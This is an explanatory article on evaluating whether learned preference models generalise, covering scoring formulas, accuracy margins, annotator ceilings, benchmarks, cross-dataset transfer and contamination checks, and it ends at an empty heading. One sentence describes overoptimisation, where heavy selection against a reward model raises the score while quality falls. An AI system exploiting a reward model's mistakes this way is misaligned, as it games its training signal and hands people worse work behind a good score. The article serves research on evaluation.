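# Testing whether learned preference models generalise beyond their training data

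## What is a learned preference model, and what would count as generalising?

A learned preference model is a program that predicts which of two texts people will prefer. Developers build one by collecting human choices between texts, usually two answers to the same prompt, and training a language model to reproduce those choices. The trained model can then compare texts that no person has read. Chatbot developers use preference models to pick the best of several drafts, or to supply the reward in reinforcement learning, a kind of training that adjusts a text generator towards whatever scores well. In both roles, the preference model is usually called a reward model. The same method can rank essays by quality, or campaign messages by how strongly they affect readers.

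All of these uses apply a model trained on a finite set of choices to cases outside that set. A model generalises to the extent that its predictions still match human judgement on those cases. The cases may be similar to the training data, such as the next prompt from the same users, or very different, such as a short story when the training data contained only emails.

### From comparisons to a score

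*Evaluating Reward Models for Language Modeling* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024) describes how preference data are usually collected. Labellers see a prompt with two or more answers and pick the better one, or mark on a scale how much better it is. Researchers then record each choice as a prompt, a chosen answer and a rejected answer. The two answers, labelled as chosen and rejected, make up a preference pair.

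Labellers can compare answers faster by ranking several at once. For InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model that learned from human feedback, they ranked between four and nine answers per prompt, according to *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). A ranking of K answers contains K(K−1)/2 pairs, so each prompt yielded between 6 and 36. These pairs overlap heavily, since every answer appears in K−1 of them. When OpenAI's researchers shuffled the pairs together as if they were unrelated, the preference model overfitted within a single pass through the data, meaning it fitted the training examples at the expense of new ones. Keeping all the pairs from one prompt together in one training step prevented the overfitting.

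A scalar preference model outputs one number per text. The standard construction takes a language model, removes the final layer that predicts the next word, and puts in its place a layer that produces a single score. To connect scores with choices, developers use a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If r(x, A) is the score of text A as an answer to prompt x, the Bradley-Terry model sets the probability that people prefer A to B at

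$$P(A \succ B \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,A)}}{e^{r(x,A)} + e^{r(x,B)}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x,A) - r(x,B))}}$$

Suppose A scores 1.2 and B scores 0.4. The gap is 0.8, e^−0.8 is about 0.45, and 1/1.45 is about 0.69, so the model predicts that A wins 69% of the time.

Training minimises the average negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the actual label:

$$L = -\frac{1}{N} \sum \ln \sigma\big(r(x, y^{+}) - r(x, y^{-})\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

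Here y⁺ is the chosen text, y⁻ the rejected one and N the number of pairs. The loss on the example pair is −ln 0.69, or 0.37, if the labeller chose A, and −ln 0.31, or 1.17, if the labeller chose B. A training step pushes the chosen score up and the rejected score down in proportion to the probability the model assigned to the wrong outcome, which is 0.31 in the first case and 0.69 in the second, so pairs that the model already gets right by a wide margin barely change the model.

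The model's prediction depends only on the difference between two responses' scores. Adding 100 to every score changes no prediction, so a score of 1.2 means nothing on its own. The loss also doesn't tie the scores for one prompt to the scores for another. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, therefore concludes that a preference model should be tested for its accuracy on held-out pairs, its calibration (whether responses given a 69% chance of being preferred are preferred 69% of the time) and what happens when someone uses it.

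Giving each text a single score also forces preferences into a ranking. If readers prefer essay A to B, B to C, and C to A, no three scores can reproduce all three choices, but a model that takes both texts at once can. *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?* (2026) compares upper bounds on the worst error of the two kinds of model, given K answers to one prompt and a fixed number of annotations for every pair. A scalar model estimates each answer's score from all K−1 comparisons that involve it, while a fully general model has only the annotations for the pair in question. The general model's bound is therefore larger by a factor of order √K, which is roughly fourfold with 16 answers. This result compares only upper bounds and assumes that one score per answer describes people's preferences, so it gives a reason why the more flexible model might generalise worse from the same data but does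 not prove that it will.

### Judges that write a verdict

A generative judge is a language model that reads the prompt and both texts and writes which text is better, sometimes after reasoning about them. According to *CAMEL* (2026), scalar models are efficient and stable but give people only a number to inspect, whereas people can read a judge's reasoning, which takes more computation the longer it is. *Reward Auditor* (2025) converts a judge's verdict into a number by taking the log-probability that the judge assigns to "A" or "B". Because this number describes the pair, A's score may change when B changes or when the two texts swap places.

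Some judges are ordinary chatbots with a suitable prompt, while others are further trained on preference data. Strictly speaking, only the latter are learned preference models, but benchmarks tend to include both.

It is not settled whether the written format helps on unfamiliar texts. *GRAM* (2025) compared a scalar model with a generative one on 1,000 test pairs from the training source and 3,000 pairs from RewardBench, a public benchmark. The scalar model did better on the first set and the generative model on the second. This is a single comparison, used to explain the choice of the generative design, and I would not conclude much from it except that one model can beat another on familiar data and do worse than it elsewhere.

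### Pairwise accuracy and its margin of error

The usual measure is pairwise accuracy, the share of preference pairs in which the model gives the chosen text the higher score. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, count an exact tie as half correct, so that guessing gives 50% on average.

A model that gets 750 of 1,000 independent pairs right has an accuracy of 75%, with a standard error of √(0.75 × 0.25 / 1,000), or about 1.4 percentage points. The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors to either side, from 72.3% to 77.7%. Halving its width takes four times as many pairs. Small subsets give much wider intervals. *JudgeBench* (Tan, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) tested five reward models on 42 pairs of answers to programming problems. Four scored exactly 50% and the fifth scored 54.8%, a difference of two pairs, while the 95% interval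 around 50% runs from about 35% to 65%.

The calculation assumes that pairs are independent, but pairs from the same ranked list are not. A 1,000-pair test drawn from lists of nine answers, each of which gives 36 pairs, would cover only about 28 prompts. Survey statisticians correct for such clustering by multiplying the variance by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of pairs per prompt and ρ is the correlation between a model's results on pairs from the same prompt. With m = 36, even a ρ of 0.1 gives a factor of 4.5. The test is then about as precise as one with 220 independent pairs, and the interval around 75% widens from ±2.7 points to ±5.7.

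Testing two models on the same pairs measures the difference between their scores more precisely than their separate intervals suggest, because pairs that both get right or both get wrong don't affect the difference. Suppose one model scores 75% and another 73% on the same 1,000 pairs, and their choices differ on 100 pairs, of which the first model gets 60 right. The 2-point difference then has an interval of about ±2 points. If each model were tested on a separate set of 1,000 pairs, the interval would be ±3.8 points.

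### How far disagreement between annotators limits accuracy

No model can match every label when some labels contradict others. OpenAI's *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) reports that labellers agreed with each other on about 73% of comparisons between summaries. Agreement ranged from about 65%, for the least proficient labellers on the hardest comparisons, to about 85%. It also depends on the quality being judged. Annotators for the benchmark *RMB* (2024) agreed 70% of the time on which answer was more helpful and 86% of the time on which was less harmful. Because of such disagreement, Lambert and colleagues put the accuracy ceiling on several older preference test sets at 60 to 70%.

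However, the highest accuracy a model can reach, its ceiling, can exceed the rate at which annotators agree. Suppose a share q of annotators prefers the more popular text of a pair. Two random annotators agree with probability q² + (1 − q)². A model that always picks the popular text matches a random annotator with probability q, which is never lower. If annotators split in the same proportion on every pair, 73% agreement would imply a ceiling of 84%. If some pairs were unanimous and the rest were coin tosses, the ceiling would be 73%. An agreement rate alone leaves the ceiling uncertain by some ten points. On the leaderboard of Lambert and colleagues, several models averaged about 75% over four older test sets, which is consistent with a ceiling above 60 to 70%, though that average mixes sets with different amounts of disagreement.

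Pooling several labellers' votes raises the ceiling on a model's measured accuracy. In the summarisation project, taking the majority label of three labellers raised their agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%. *TASTE* (2026), a dataset of designers' choices between AI-generated graphic designs, estimates a typical rater's accuracy with a method that would also work for text. It takes the share of the panel that sided with the majority on each pair, then averages those shares over all pairs. With five raters, the result was 0.741. A model can beat this by siding with the majority every time, but the researchers treat anything above 0.78 on their data as a probable sign of leaked test data or faulty labels. The method somewhat overstates the raters' accuracy. The researchers describe it as comparing one rater with the other four, but when a panel splits 3–2, removing any rater in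 the majority leaves a 2–2 tie, and the formula still counts that rater as right.

More careful annotators would remove only part of the disagreement. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examined the individual votes in two datasets and found that annotators diverged on about 39% of the pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. In samples of these diverging pairs, differences over length played a part in 38% for MultiPref and 44% for HelpSteer2, and aesthetic taste in 14% and 22%. Vague prompts that allowed two readings were also common. Better annotation can't raise a ceiling that comes from taste, which matters a good deal for models of writing quality. Data cleaning can hide this ceiling, because the public version of HelpSteer2 leaves out the pairs with high disagreement, and a test on the remaining pairs has a higher ceiling than a test on the full set.

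Accuracy also doesn't show how a model behaves on pairs that annotators disagree about. Zhang and colleagues trained a Bradley-Terry model on MultiPref's majority labels. When annotators agreed, it gave the higher-scoring text an average probability of 0.79 of being preferred. When most annotators had called the pair a tie, the average was still 0.66. Their models were about as decisive on pairs that split the annotators as on pairs where the annotators agreed.

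### What can be new at test time

The weakest test of generalisation changes only the pairs. If a researcher shuffles all the pairs and holds out a tenth, many test prompts will also appear in the training data, and if the pairs come from ranked lists, so will many of the responses. High accuracy may then show only that the model has memorised which responses were preferred. Splitting the data by prompt prevents this. InstructGPT's developers went further and split by user, so that nobody whose prompts were in the training data contributed to the test. This was sensible because one customer's prompts can be near copies of each other.

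A new text generator is a harder change, because a preference model can learn patterns specific to the language models that wrote its training answers. Tan and colleagues used the same procedure to build two sets of pairs, one from GPT-4o's answers and one from Claude 3.5 Sonnet's. As a judge, Claude 3.5 Sonnet was right on 64.3% of the first set and 44.8% of the second. The questions also differed between the sets, because the procedure keeps only those that the generator answers correctly on some attempts and wrongly on others.

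Genre and subject, or surface wording, can change while the kind of prompt and the annotators stay the same. These changes are worth testing separately, because the type of reward model that generalises better to one may not do so to the other. Razin and colleagues trained two types of reward model on one dataset of chat answers, starting from the same six language models. One type used the added scoring layer; the other derived its score from the probability that the language model assigns to a text, relative to a reference model. The scoring-layer models were more often the more accurate on paraphrases and translations of familiar material, but the other type did as well or better on mathematics and code.

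New annotators bring different tastes and, when judging persuasiveness, different prior opinions. For InstructGPT, OpenAI hired a second group of labellers who had produced no training data. They agreed with one another 77.3% of the time, compared with 72.6% for the training labellers, so their judgements were no noisier. But they came from the same vendors, so they differed only modestly from the original group, and testing on them gives little evidence about groups such as literary editors or undecided voters.

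The last change comes from using the model to choose between texts. A developer who generates 32 drafts and keeps the one with the highest score selects partly for quality and partly for the model's mistakes, and the chosen drafts can differ from anything in the training data. With enough selection, the score may keep rising while quality falls, which researchers call overoptimisation.

"The model generalises" is too vague to check. A checkable claim would be "the model is right on 74% of pairs from unseen prompts, with the same generators, genre and annotator pool as in training", though this leaves open how accurate the model is under harder changes, such as new generators, genres or annotators.

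### Five general benchmarks

Much of the evidence on general-purpose reward models comes from five public benchmarks. The earliest, RewardBench (Lambert and colleagues), has items on chat, safety and reasoning. Its successor, RewardBench 2 (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025), has harder items, about 70% of which use previously unpublished user prompts.

Liu, Yao and colleagues (2024) designed *RM-Bench* to separate substance from style. They wrote a right and a wrong answer to each prompt, mostly with the same language model, and produced both in three versions: concise, detailed, and detailed with headings and lists. Comparing every right version with every wrong one gives nine results per prompt. The "hard" score averages the three results in which the wrong answer has the more elaborate style. A leading preference model of the time scored 46.6% on this measure, which is below chance.

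*How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024) introduces Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE), which has two parts. The first contains 16,038 votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two anonymous chatbots, and the second contains 2,555 prompts with 32 answers each. JudgeBench is the smallest, with 350 pairs.

| Benchmark | One item | Source of the labels | Chance score |
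|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | One chosen and one rejected text | Human-checked pairs, such as correct against buggy code; annotators' choices in the older test sets | 50% |
| RewardBench 2 | One correct and three wrong texts | Checking programs, agreement between two language models, majority votes, rubrics, manual checks | 25%, with separate scoring for questions that have several right answers |
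| RM-Bench | One right and one wrong answer, each in three styles | Human fact checks, unit tests, known answers; for safety, whether the text refuses | 50% |
| PPE, human votes | Answers from two chatbots | 6,120 users; accuracy leaves out ties | 50% |
| PPE, correctness | 32 answers from one model; accuracy uses pairs of one right and one wrong | Automatic checks | 50% |
| JudgeBench | One right and one wrong answer from the same model | Known answers and test programs | 50% for scalar models |

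Most of these labels record correctness, so they largely avoid the annotator ceiling. But a model that is excellent at spotting a wrong sum can still be poor at telling a lively paragraph from a dull one. PPE's votes come closest to what a test of writing quality needs, but they are again subject to annotator disagreement.

Scores from benchmarks with different formats can't be compared directly. On RewardBench 2, a model has to pick the best of four texts, so it must score the correct one above three others. If those three comparisons were independent, a model that is right on 90% of pairs would be right on 0.9³, or 73%, of items. Malik and colleagues report that models score about 20 points lower on RewardBench 2 than on RewardBench, and some of that drop may come from the change in format.

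In JudgeBench, Tan and colleagues show each pair to a judge twice, once in each order, and count contradictory verdicts as wrong. They give 50% as the random baseline, which is correct for a scalar model because its scores do not depend on order. But a judge that guessed independently each time would be right both times on only 25% of pairs. The Prometheus 2 judges scored 35 to 40%, which is better than such guessing, and PandaLM scored 13%, which is worse.

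## Does the model still agree with people on datasets it was not trained on?

The data that researchers hold out of training determine what a test can show. The table lists four ways to hold out data, from the weakest test to the strongest.

| New at test time | What high accuracy shows | What might still explain it |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs, drawn at random | The model learned something from the labels | Memory of prompts and responses that also appear in training |
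| Prompts | Predictions hold for new requests from the same source | Habits of the same text generators and annotators |
| Authors or text generators | The model does not depend on recognising particular writers | Labelling rules and kinds of prompt specific to the dataset |
| A whole dataset | Some of what the model learned holds when prompts, texts and annotators all change | A shortcut that works in both datasets |

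Researchers also split data by date, as the creators of the story benchmark LitBench did, or by topic and audience when they study persuasion.

Even a model's score on a new dataset can overstate how well it generalises, because the same shortcuts often work across datasets. *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (Le, Cao and colleagues, 2026) measured response lengths in three public helpfulness datasets. The chosen response was the longer one in 56 to 59% of pairs, so a model that had learned only to prefer longer text would beat chance on all three.

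*PersRM-R1* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) trained generative judges to decide which of two texts better matches the style of a writing sample. Its data came from 71 authors, with 63 used for training, three for validation and five for the 334 test pairs. The larger judge was right on about 94% of the test pairs. It was also right on 92.3% of 439 pairs from blogs, interviews and chat logs, genres absent from its training. The judge can't have memorised the test authors' styles, so it must have learned something more general about matching style. But with only five test authors, one unusual writer could move the result by several points. The labels also record which text matches an author, not which text readers preferred, so high accuracy here is little evidence that the judge can predict what people like.

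### The transfer matrix

Researchers test transfer between datasets by training one model on each dataset and testing every model on all of them. The results form a transfer matrix, with one row per training dataset and one column per test dataset. The diagonal contains the in-distribution results. *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) includes such a matrix for three public datasets, and on most test sets the best model was the one trained on the same dataset.

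In May 2026, Le and colleagues published larger matrices covering three helpfulness datasets and three harmlessness datasets. For helpfulness they used Anthropic Helpful, which records people's choices between short chatbot answers; HelpSteer3, which has graded judgements from several annotators; and UltraFeedback, whose labels come from GPT-4's ratings rather than people. For harmlessness they used Anthropic Harmless; PKU-SafeRLHF, whose labels mark the safer response; and RAIL, which applies several responsible-AI criteria. The next table gives the percentage accuracy of scalar preference models trained from Llama 3.1 8B on the helpfulness datasets' own labels. Each figure is an average over three training runs.

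| Trained on | Tested on Anthropic Helpful | Tested on HelpSteer3 | Tested on UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic Helpful | **72.6** | 67.8 | 71.5 |
| HelpSteer3 | 61.0 | **79.3** | 73.5 |
| UltraFeedback | 64.7 | 71.3 | **77.3** |

Comparing scores along a row can mislead, because some test sets are harder than others. The HelpSteer3 model scores 79.3% on its own test set but 61.0% on Anthropic Helpful, a drop of 18.4 points before rounding. Even the model trained on Anthropic Helpful scores only 72.6% there, so about 6.7 points of the drop reflect a harder or noisier test. Comparing models down a column isolates the other 11.7 points, which come from training on a different dataset. This loss is large enough that the HelpSteer3 model does only slightly better than always picking the longer response, which needs no training and would be right on about 59% of Anthropic Helpful pairs.

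Across all 24 transfers in the study, which used two families of language model, transfer lowered accuracy by an average of 5.2 points. The mean drop, calculated from the raw accuracies, was 8.4 points for helpfulness and 2.0 for harmlessness. The harmlessness figure is low partly because models trained on other datasets did better on PKU-SafeRLHF's test pairs than models trained on PKU-SafeRLHF itself. The Llama model trained on PKU-SafeRLHF scored 89.3% on these pairs, while those trained on Anthropic Harmless and RAIL scored 92.6% and 96.5%. The Qwen models showed the same pattern. Perhaps PKU-SafeRLHF's test pairs are clear-cut and its training labels noisier, though the accuracies alone can't establish this. Models trained on PKU-SafeRLHF transferred poorly to RAIL, scoring about 10 points lower than models trained on RAIL, so a small average drop doesn't rule out a large one for a particular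 transfer.

### When a smaller model supplies the labels

The study mainly examined weak-to-strong training, in which a small model labels data for a larger one. Researchers use it to imitate people supervising AI systems more capable than themselves. Le and colleagues trained a small teacher on the original labels of half the training pairs. The teacher then assigned a preference probability to each pair in the other half, and a larger student learned to reproduce those probabilities. The teachers were Llama 3.2 1B and Qwen3 1.7B, and the students were Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B. None of these models was trained on data from the target dataset, which was used to test transfer.

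Two of the study's measures compare the student with its teacher. Write A_w for the teacher's accuracy, A_m for the student's, S for the source dataset, which supplied the training data, and T for the target. Absolute OOD Gain (AOG) is the student's advantage on the target. Net Transfer Score (NTS) subtracts any accuracy that the student lost on the source:

$$\text{AOG} = A_m(T) - A_w(T), \qquad \text{NTS} = \text{AOG} - \max\big(0,\; A_w(S) - A_m(S)\big)$$

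Suppose the teacher scores 70% on the source and 60% on the target, and the student scores 68% and 63%. The student's gain on the target is 63 − 60 = 3 points, but it lost 70 − 68 = 2 points on the source, so its net score is 3 − 2 = 1. If it had scored 70% or more on the source, its net score would have been 3.

Neither measure shows whether the student is accurate, because a student can beat a teacher whose accuracy is close to chance and still be close to chance itself. The raw accuracies therefore matter more. The following accuracies, in percent, are for models with HelpSteer3 as the source.

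| | Llama, HelpSteer3 | Llama, Anthropic Helpful | Llama, UltraFeedback | Qwen, HelpSteer3 | Qwen, Anthropic Helpful | Qwen, UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 74.0 | 53.0 | 63.9 | 75.7 | 59.4 | 67.4 |
| Plain student | 75.7 | 54.4 | 68.7 | 72.7 | 59.4 | 67.6 |
| Anchored student | 77.6 | 61.2 | 71.8 | 76.1 | 56.8 | 72.1 |
| 8B model with original labels | 79.3 | 61.0 | 73.5 | 79.2 | 58.4 | 71.9 |

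The plain Llama student has a gain of 1.5 points on Anthropic Helpful, but it is right on only 54.4% of the pairs. A reader who saw only its 75.7% on HelpSteer3 would expect much higher accuracy.

Le and colleagues propose the anchored student as a remedy. They suspect that a pretrained language model already represents much of what matters for judging text, and that fine-tuning on one dataset pushes these representations towards features peculiar to that dataset. Their method, representation anchoring, keeps a frozen copy of the original model during training. At each step, it computes the average squared distance between the student's and the frozen copy's final-layer representations of the response, and adds this distance, multiplied by a small constant, to the training loss. The frozen copy is not needed after training. In a representative run, the method added 14% to training time.

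On Llama, anchoring raised the gain on Anthropic Helpful from 1.5 to 8.2 points. The weakest of the three penalties tested worked best, which suggests that students need only light restraint. Other kinds of restraint also helped. Stopping training early gave gains of 3.8 points on Anthropic Helpful and 6.3 on UltraFeedback. Penalising changes to the model's weights, rather than its representations, gave 4.2 and 9.0. Anchoring did better than this weight penalty on Anthropic Helpful but slightly worse on UltraFeedback, where it gained 7.9 points.

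Anchoring failed in Qwen's transfer from HelpSteer3 to Anthropic Helpful, where the anchored student scored 56.8%, 2.6 points below its teacher's 59.4%. Changing the penalty or the anchored layer did not fix this. The teacher's labels were not the main problem, because an 8B model trained on the original HelpSteer3 labels also did worse than the teacher. In several other transfers, the anchored student beat its teacher but did worse than the plain student. The largest of these losses was in Llama's transfer from Anthropic Helpful to HelpSteer3, where the plain student scored 68.9% and the anchored student 66.3%.

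Across all the transfers, plain students scored 6.4 points below a model trained on the target dataset's own labels, anchored students 5.5 points below, and models trained on the source dataset's original labels 5.2 points below. Anchoring therefore recovered most of the accuracy lost to the teacher's imperfect labels, but the larger loss from changing datasets remained.

### The same data, but a different way of computing the score

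Transfer also depends on how a model computes its score. The two designs that Razin and colleagues compared, explicit and implicit reward models, differ in nothing else. An explicit model has a scoring layer, which multiplies h, the language model's internal representation of the prompt and response, by a learned set of weights u. An implicit model takes its score from the response's probability:

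$$r_{\text{explicit}}(x,y) = u \cdot h_{x,y}, \qquad r_{\text{implicit}}(x,y) = \beta \ln \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

Here π(y | x) is the probability that the trained model writes response y to prompt x, π_ref is the same probability for the reference copy, and β is a constant.

The researchers trained both designs on UltraFeedback, using language models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. On UltraFeedback's own test set, explicit models averaged 75.2% accuracy and implicit ones 64.6%. They then had GPT-4.1 paraphrase the test responses or translate them into French and Spanish, keeping the original labels. Accuracy fell to 66.5% for explicit models and 60.2% for implicit ones. On mathematics and code, implicit models scored higher, at 72.0% compared with 62.1% for explicit ones.

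A smaller experiment helps explain the difference on reworded text. The prompts asked whether the model agreed with a statement. The chosen responses expressed agreement, and the rejected ones expressed disagreement. Both kinds of model learned to rank the original responses perfectly. On paraphrases of those responses, explicit models were right every time, but implicit models were right only about 2% of the time, almost always ranking reworded disagreement above reworded agreement.

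The cause lies in what one training step does to a response that the model has not seen. If the internal representations stay fixed, the explicit model's score for a new response ȳ to a prompt x̄ changes by approximately

$$\Delta r_{\text{explicit}}(\bar{x},\bar{y}) = \eta\, g\; h_{\bar{x},\bar{y}} \cdot \big(h_{x,y^{+}} - h_{x,y^{-}}\big)$$

where η is the step size and g is the probability that the model gave to the wrong outcome. The score rises if the new response's representation is closer to the chosen response's than to the rejected one's, whatever words it contains. An implicit model can raise a response's score only by making its words more likely. Since the probabilities of all possible next words sum to one, making "yes" more likely takes probability away from alternatives such as "certainly". A paraphrase of the chosen response can therefore lose score. For one-word responses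 and fixed representations, Razin and colleagues prove that an implicit model stays at 50% on unseen words however long it trains. An explicit model can do better if its representations separate good responses from bad ones.

Another experiment tested whether implicit models do worse because they must learn to write good responses as well as recognise them. The task was to recognise Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a network that visit every point once and return to the start. The implicit model was right on 99.3% of unseen test pairs but produced no correct routes, so it had learned to recognise correct answers without learning to write them.

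Sensitivity to wording doesn't explain why implicit models did better on mathematics and code, and the researchers leave that question open. When they trained both designs on mathematics instead, explicit models scored 50.5% on chat and code and implicit models scored 51.7%, both close to chance.

### When the prompt shows what the reader wants

People who ask for the same thing may want different answers. *RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026) introduces a benchmark that tests whether preference models adapt to these differences. It has 1,097 tasks in chat, writing, reasoning and safety. Each task has four responses, written by language models, that differ in formality, conciseness, technicality, objectivity and structure. For each response, a language model wrote a prompt that made that response the most suitable of the four, and the researchers added two rewordings of each prompt. In one item, a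 terse definition of armed robbery is the right answer for someone drafting legal documents, and a chatty explanation is right for someone preparing a safety workshop for teenagers.

Each of the four responses is right for one prompt. A model that ranks them in the same order for every prompt therefore picks the right one exactly 25% of the time and gets exactly 50% of pairs right, which is chance on both measures. Accuracy above chance comes from using the prompt.

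Qwen3-235B, a general language model prompted to rank all four responses, picked the right one 49.27% of the time, the highest rate among 24 models. The best scalar model, Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, nearly matched it at 49.16% with about one-thirtieth as many parameters. Given pairs of responses, both models picked the right one about 70% of the time. The scalar model was much more consistent, ranking the four responses in the same order for all three wordings of a prompt 58% of the time, compared with 16% for Qwen3-235B. On writing tasks, the scalar model picked the right response out of four 45.2% of the time.

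Some prompted models scored well below chance. Qwen2.5-7B, for example, got 33% of writing pairs right when Zhou and Li had it grade each response from 1 to 10. Such grades often tie, and the benchmark counts a tie as an error, so the coarse scale partly explains the low scores. These scores are not comparable with accuracies that count a tie as half correct.

The 49.27% figure measures agreement with answers set by how the researchers built each item, not agreement with a diverse public. Language models wrote the prompts and responses. People inspected a random fifth of the items, but nobody collected readers' preferences. The result shows that current models often miss what a prompt implies about its reader. Real readers also have tastes that no prompt mentions, and a model given only the prompt and the responses cannot account for them.

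### Did the model fail, or did the new annotators want something else?

A preference model's accuracy can drop on a new dataset for three reasons. The new labels may be noisier, or the texts in each pair may be closer in quality. The new annotators may have valued different things. Or the model may misjudge the new texts even by the standards of the people whose choices it was trained on. Only the third is a failure to generalise those people's preferences, but all three matter to anyone who wants to use the model on the new data.

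Training a second model on the new dataset gives a rough estimate of the effect of noise and difficulty, as with the 6.7 points for Anthropic Helpful. The estimate depends on the quality of the second model, and a model trained on the new dataset's own labels isn't always the best available, as happened with PKU-SafeRLHF.

The remaining 11.7 points could come from either of the other causes. Le and colleagues acknowledge that their datasets differ in many ways at once. Chosen responses average 389 tokens (words or parts of words) in HelpSteer3 and 56 in Anthropic Helpful, and the annotators and their instructions differ too. One of their comparisons suggests a real difference in values. They tested a labelling method called SEAM, in which the large model writes reasons based on general principles and the small teacher then chooses the label. A Qwen student trained on SEAM's labels for HelpSteer3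 scored 64.2% on HelpSteer3 and 67.6% on Anthropic Helpful. The same base model, trained on HelpSteer3's original labels, scored 79.2% and 58.4%. The model that agreed more with HelpSteer3's annotators therefore agreed less with Anthropic's. This could be because the two groups wanted different things, but it could also be because the original labels taught the model a shortcut that works only in HelpSteer3.

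Relabelling is a more direct test. The researcher asks the original annotators, or new people who follow the original instructions, to label a sample of pairs from the new dataset. Suppose a model is right on 79% of its own test pairs and 61% of the new ones. If the original annotators' labels for the new pairs match the model's choices 77% of the time, the model has carried their preferences over to the new texts, and the new dataset's annotators have different preferences. If the match is only 62%, the model has probably failed to generalise. A sample of 500 independent pairs gives a margin of error of about 4 points, enough to distinguish these outcomes. The researcher should also check how often the original annotators agree with each other on the new pairs, because a low match may mean only that they found those pairs hard. GPT-4 labelled UltraFeedback, so relabelling for a model trained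 on that dataset requires no recruitment if the same version of GPT-4 is still available.

Razin and colleagues instead kept the labels and changed the texts, by paraphrasing and translating them. Their explicit models lost almost 9 points, which different annotators can't explain because the labels were the same. Some of the loss may come from labels that were no longer correct for the new texts. If an annotator preferred a response for its phrasing, a paraphrase can remove the reason for that choice.

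It also helps to look at which pairs the model gets wrong. Errors on pairs that split the new annotators may be little more than noise, but errors on pairs where they all agreed need another explanation. When there is only one annotator per pair, response time can hint at the strength of a preference, since people tend to choose faster when it is strong. Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025) warn in *ResponseRank* that response times also depend on the annotator's usual speed and the task's complexity, so they compare times only within similar groups, such as one annotator's choices.

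The right fix depends on why the model disagrees with people on a new dataset. If it misjudges unfamiliar texts, training it on more varied texts labelled by the same annotators should help. If the new readers' preferences differ from those annotators', no amount of such data will help, and the developer needs labels from the new readers or a model that takes a description of the reader as part of its input. Scores on RMGAP suggest that current models would make only partial use of such a description.

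## Did the test data leak into the training data?

High accuracy on a supposedly new dataset is poor evidence that a preference model generalises if the model was trained on the same material. This contamination can happen in several ways, which differ in how much they raise the model's accuracy and how easily researchers can detect them.

### How test data get into training

Leakage does the least damage when only the prompt is copied. Suppose a test item compares two answers to "Why do cats purr?", and the training data contain the same question with two other answers. The model hasn't seen the test answers or their label, but it may have learned what a good answer to that question contains. This helps most when only one answer is right. If every preferred answer to a sum in the training data gave 42, the model can favour a test answer that gives 42.

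Copied pairs are worse, because a model can answer correctly just by memorising which text was chosen. They can enter training when researchers reuse public data. *Probing Preference Representations* (Huo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) builds a benchmark from HelpSteer and PKU-SafeRLHF, two public datasets in which each response is rated for qualities such as helpfulness or harm. *Skywork-Reward* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) lists both datasets among the sources of Preference 700K, a collection of about 700,000 pairs used to train many public reward models. A model trained on that collection may have learned from the same ratings it is tested on, if the benchmark and the collection use the same portions of the datasets.

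Test text can also reach the model before preference training, since the base language model was usually trained on a large part of the public web. The correctness half of PPE uses questions from published tests such as MATH and MMLU, and a base model that has memorised the official answers can pick the right response without following its reasoning. For writing quality, the base model's training data may include a well-known story together with its reviews.

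Leakage can also occur without copied text, when GPT-4 labels both the training pairs and the test pairs. A preference model can then score well by learning GPT-4's preferences, including those that human readers don't share.

### Searching for copied text

The usual check is n-gram matching, where an n-gram is a run of n consecutive words. A program lists every run of, say, seven words in each test prompt and searches the training prompts for the same runs. "Explain to a young child why the sky looks blue at noon" has 12 words, so it contains six runs of seven. A training prompt that repeats any of the six counts as a match.

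This is fast, and the matches are easy to inspect by hand, but it depends on exact wording. "Why is the sky blue at midday? Write for a five-year-old" is a request for nearly the same text as the first prompt, but the two share no run of seven words. The method can also miss translations. *Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work in which contamination crossed from one language to another and the standard checks missed it. Prompts with fewer than seven words, such as "Name a color of the rainbow" from RewardBench 2, can never match. False alarms also occur, because unrelated prompts can share a stock phrase such as "write a Python function that takes a list". Requiring longer runs reduces false alarms but misses more lightly edited copies.

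Embedding similarity can catch rewordings. A language model converts each prompt into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. For a test prompt with embedding a and a training prompt with embedding b, the program calculates the cosine similarity:

$$\text{sim}(a,b) = \frac{a \cdot b}{\lVert a \rVert \, \lVert b \rVert}$$

The result is 1 when the two lists point in the same direction and lower otherwise. The researcher then reads the pairs of prompts that score above some threshold. Comparing 3,000 test prompts with 80,000 training prompts takes 240 million of these calculations, which is little work for a modern computer.

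Comparing embeddings produces different errors. "Solve 3x + 5 = 20" and "Solve 3x + 5 = 26" have very similar embeddings but different answers, so a match may be harmless. A test question pasted into the middle of a long training prompt may go unnoticed, because the rest of the prompt dominates the embedding. There is also no natural similarity threshold, because a low one flags any two prompts on the same subject and a high one misses loose paraphrases. It makes sense to run both methods and read a sample of what each finds.

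A search that covers only prompts can't show whether the whole preference pair was copied. To find out, the researcher has to match the responses and compare the labels too. Neither search works on pretraining data that a developer keeps secret, so some researchers examine the language model's output instead. One method that Li and colleagues mention looks for peaks in the output distribution, which can indicate memorised text. A scalar preference model outputs a score rather than text, so a researcher would have to run such a check on its base model. Searching for copied text also can't reveal whether the same labeller labelled the training and test data.

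### Skywork and RewardBench

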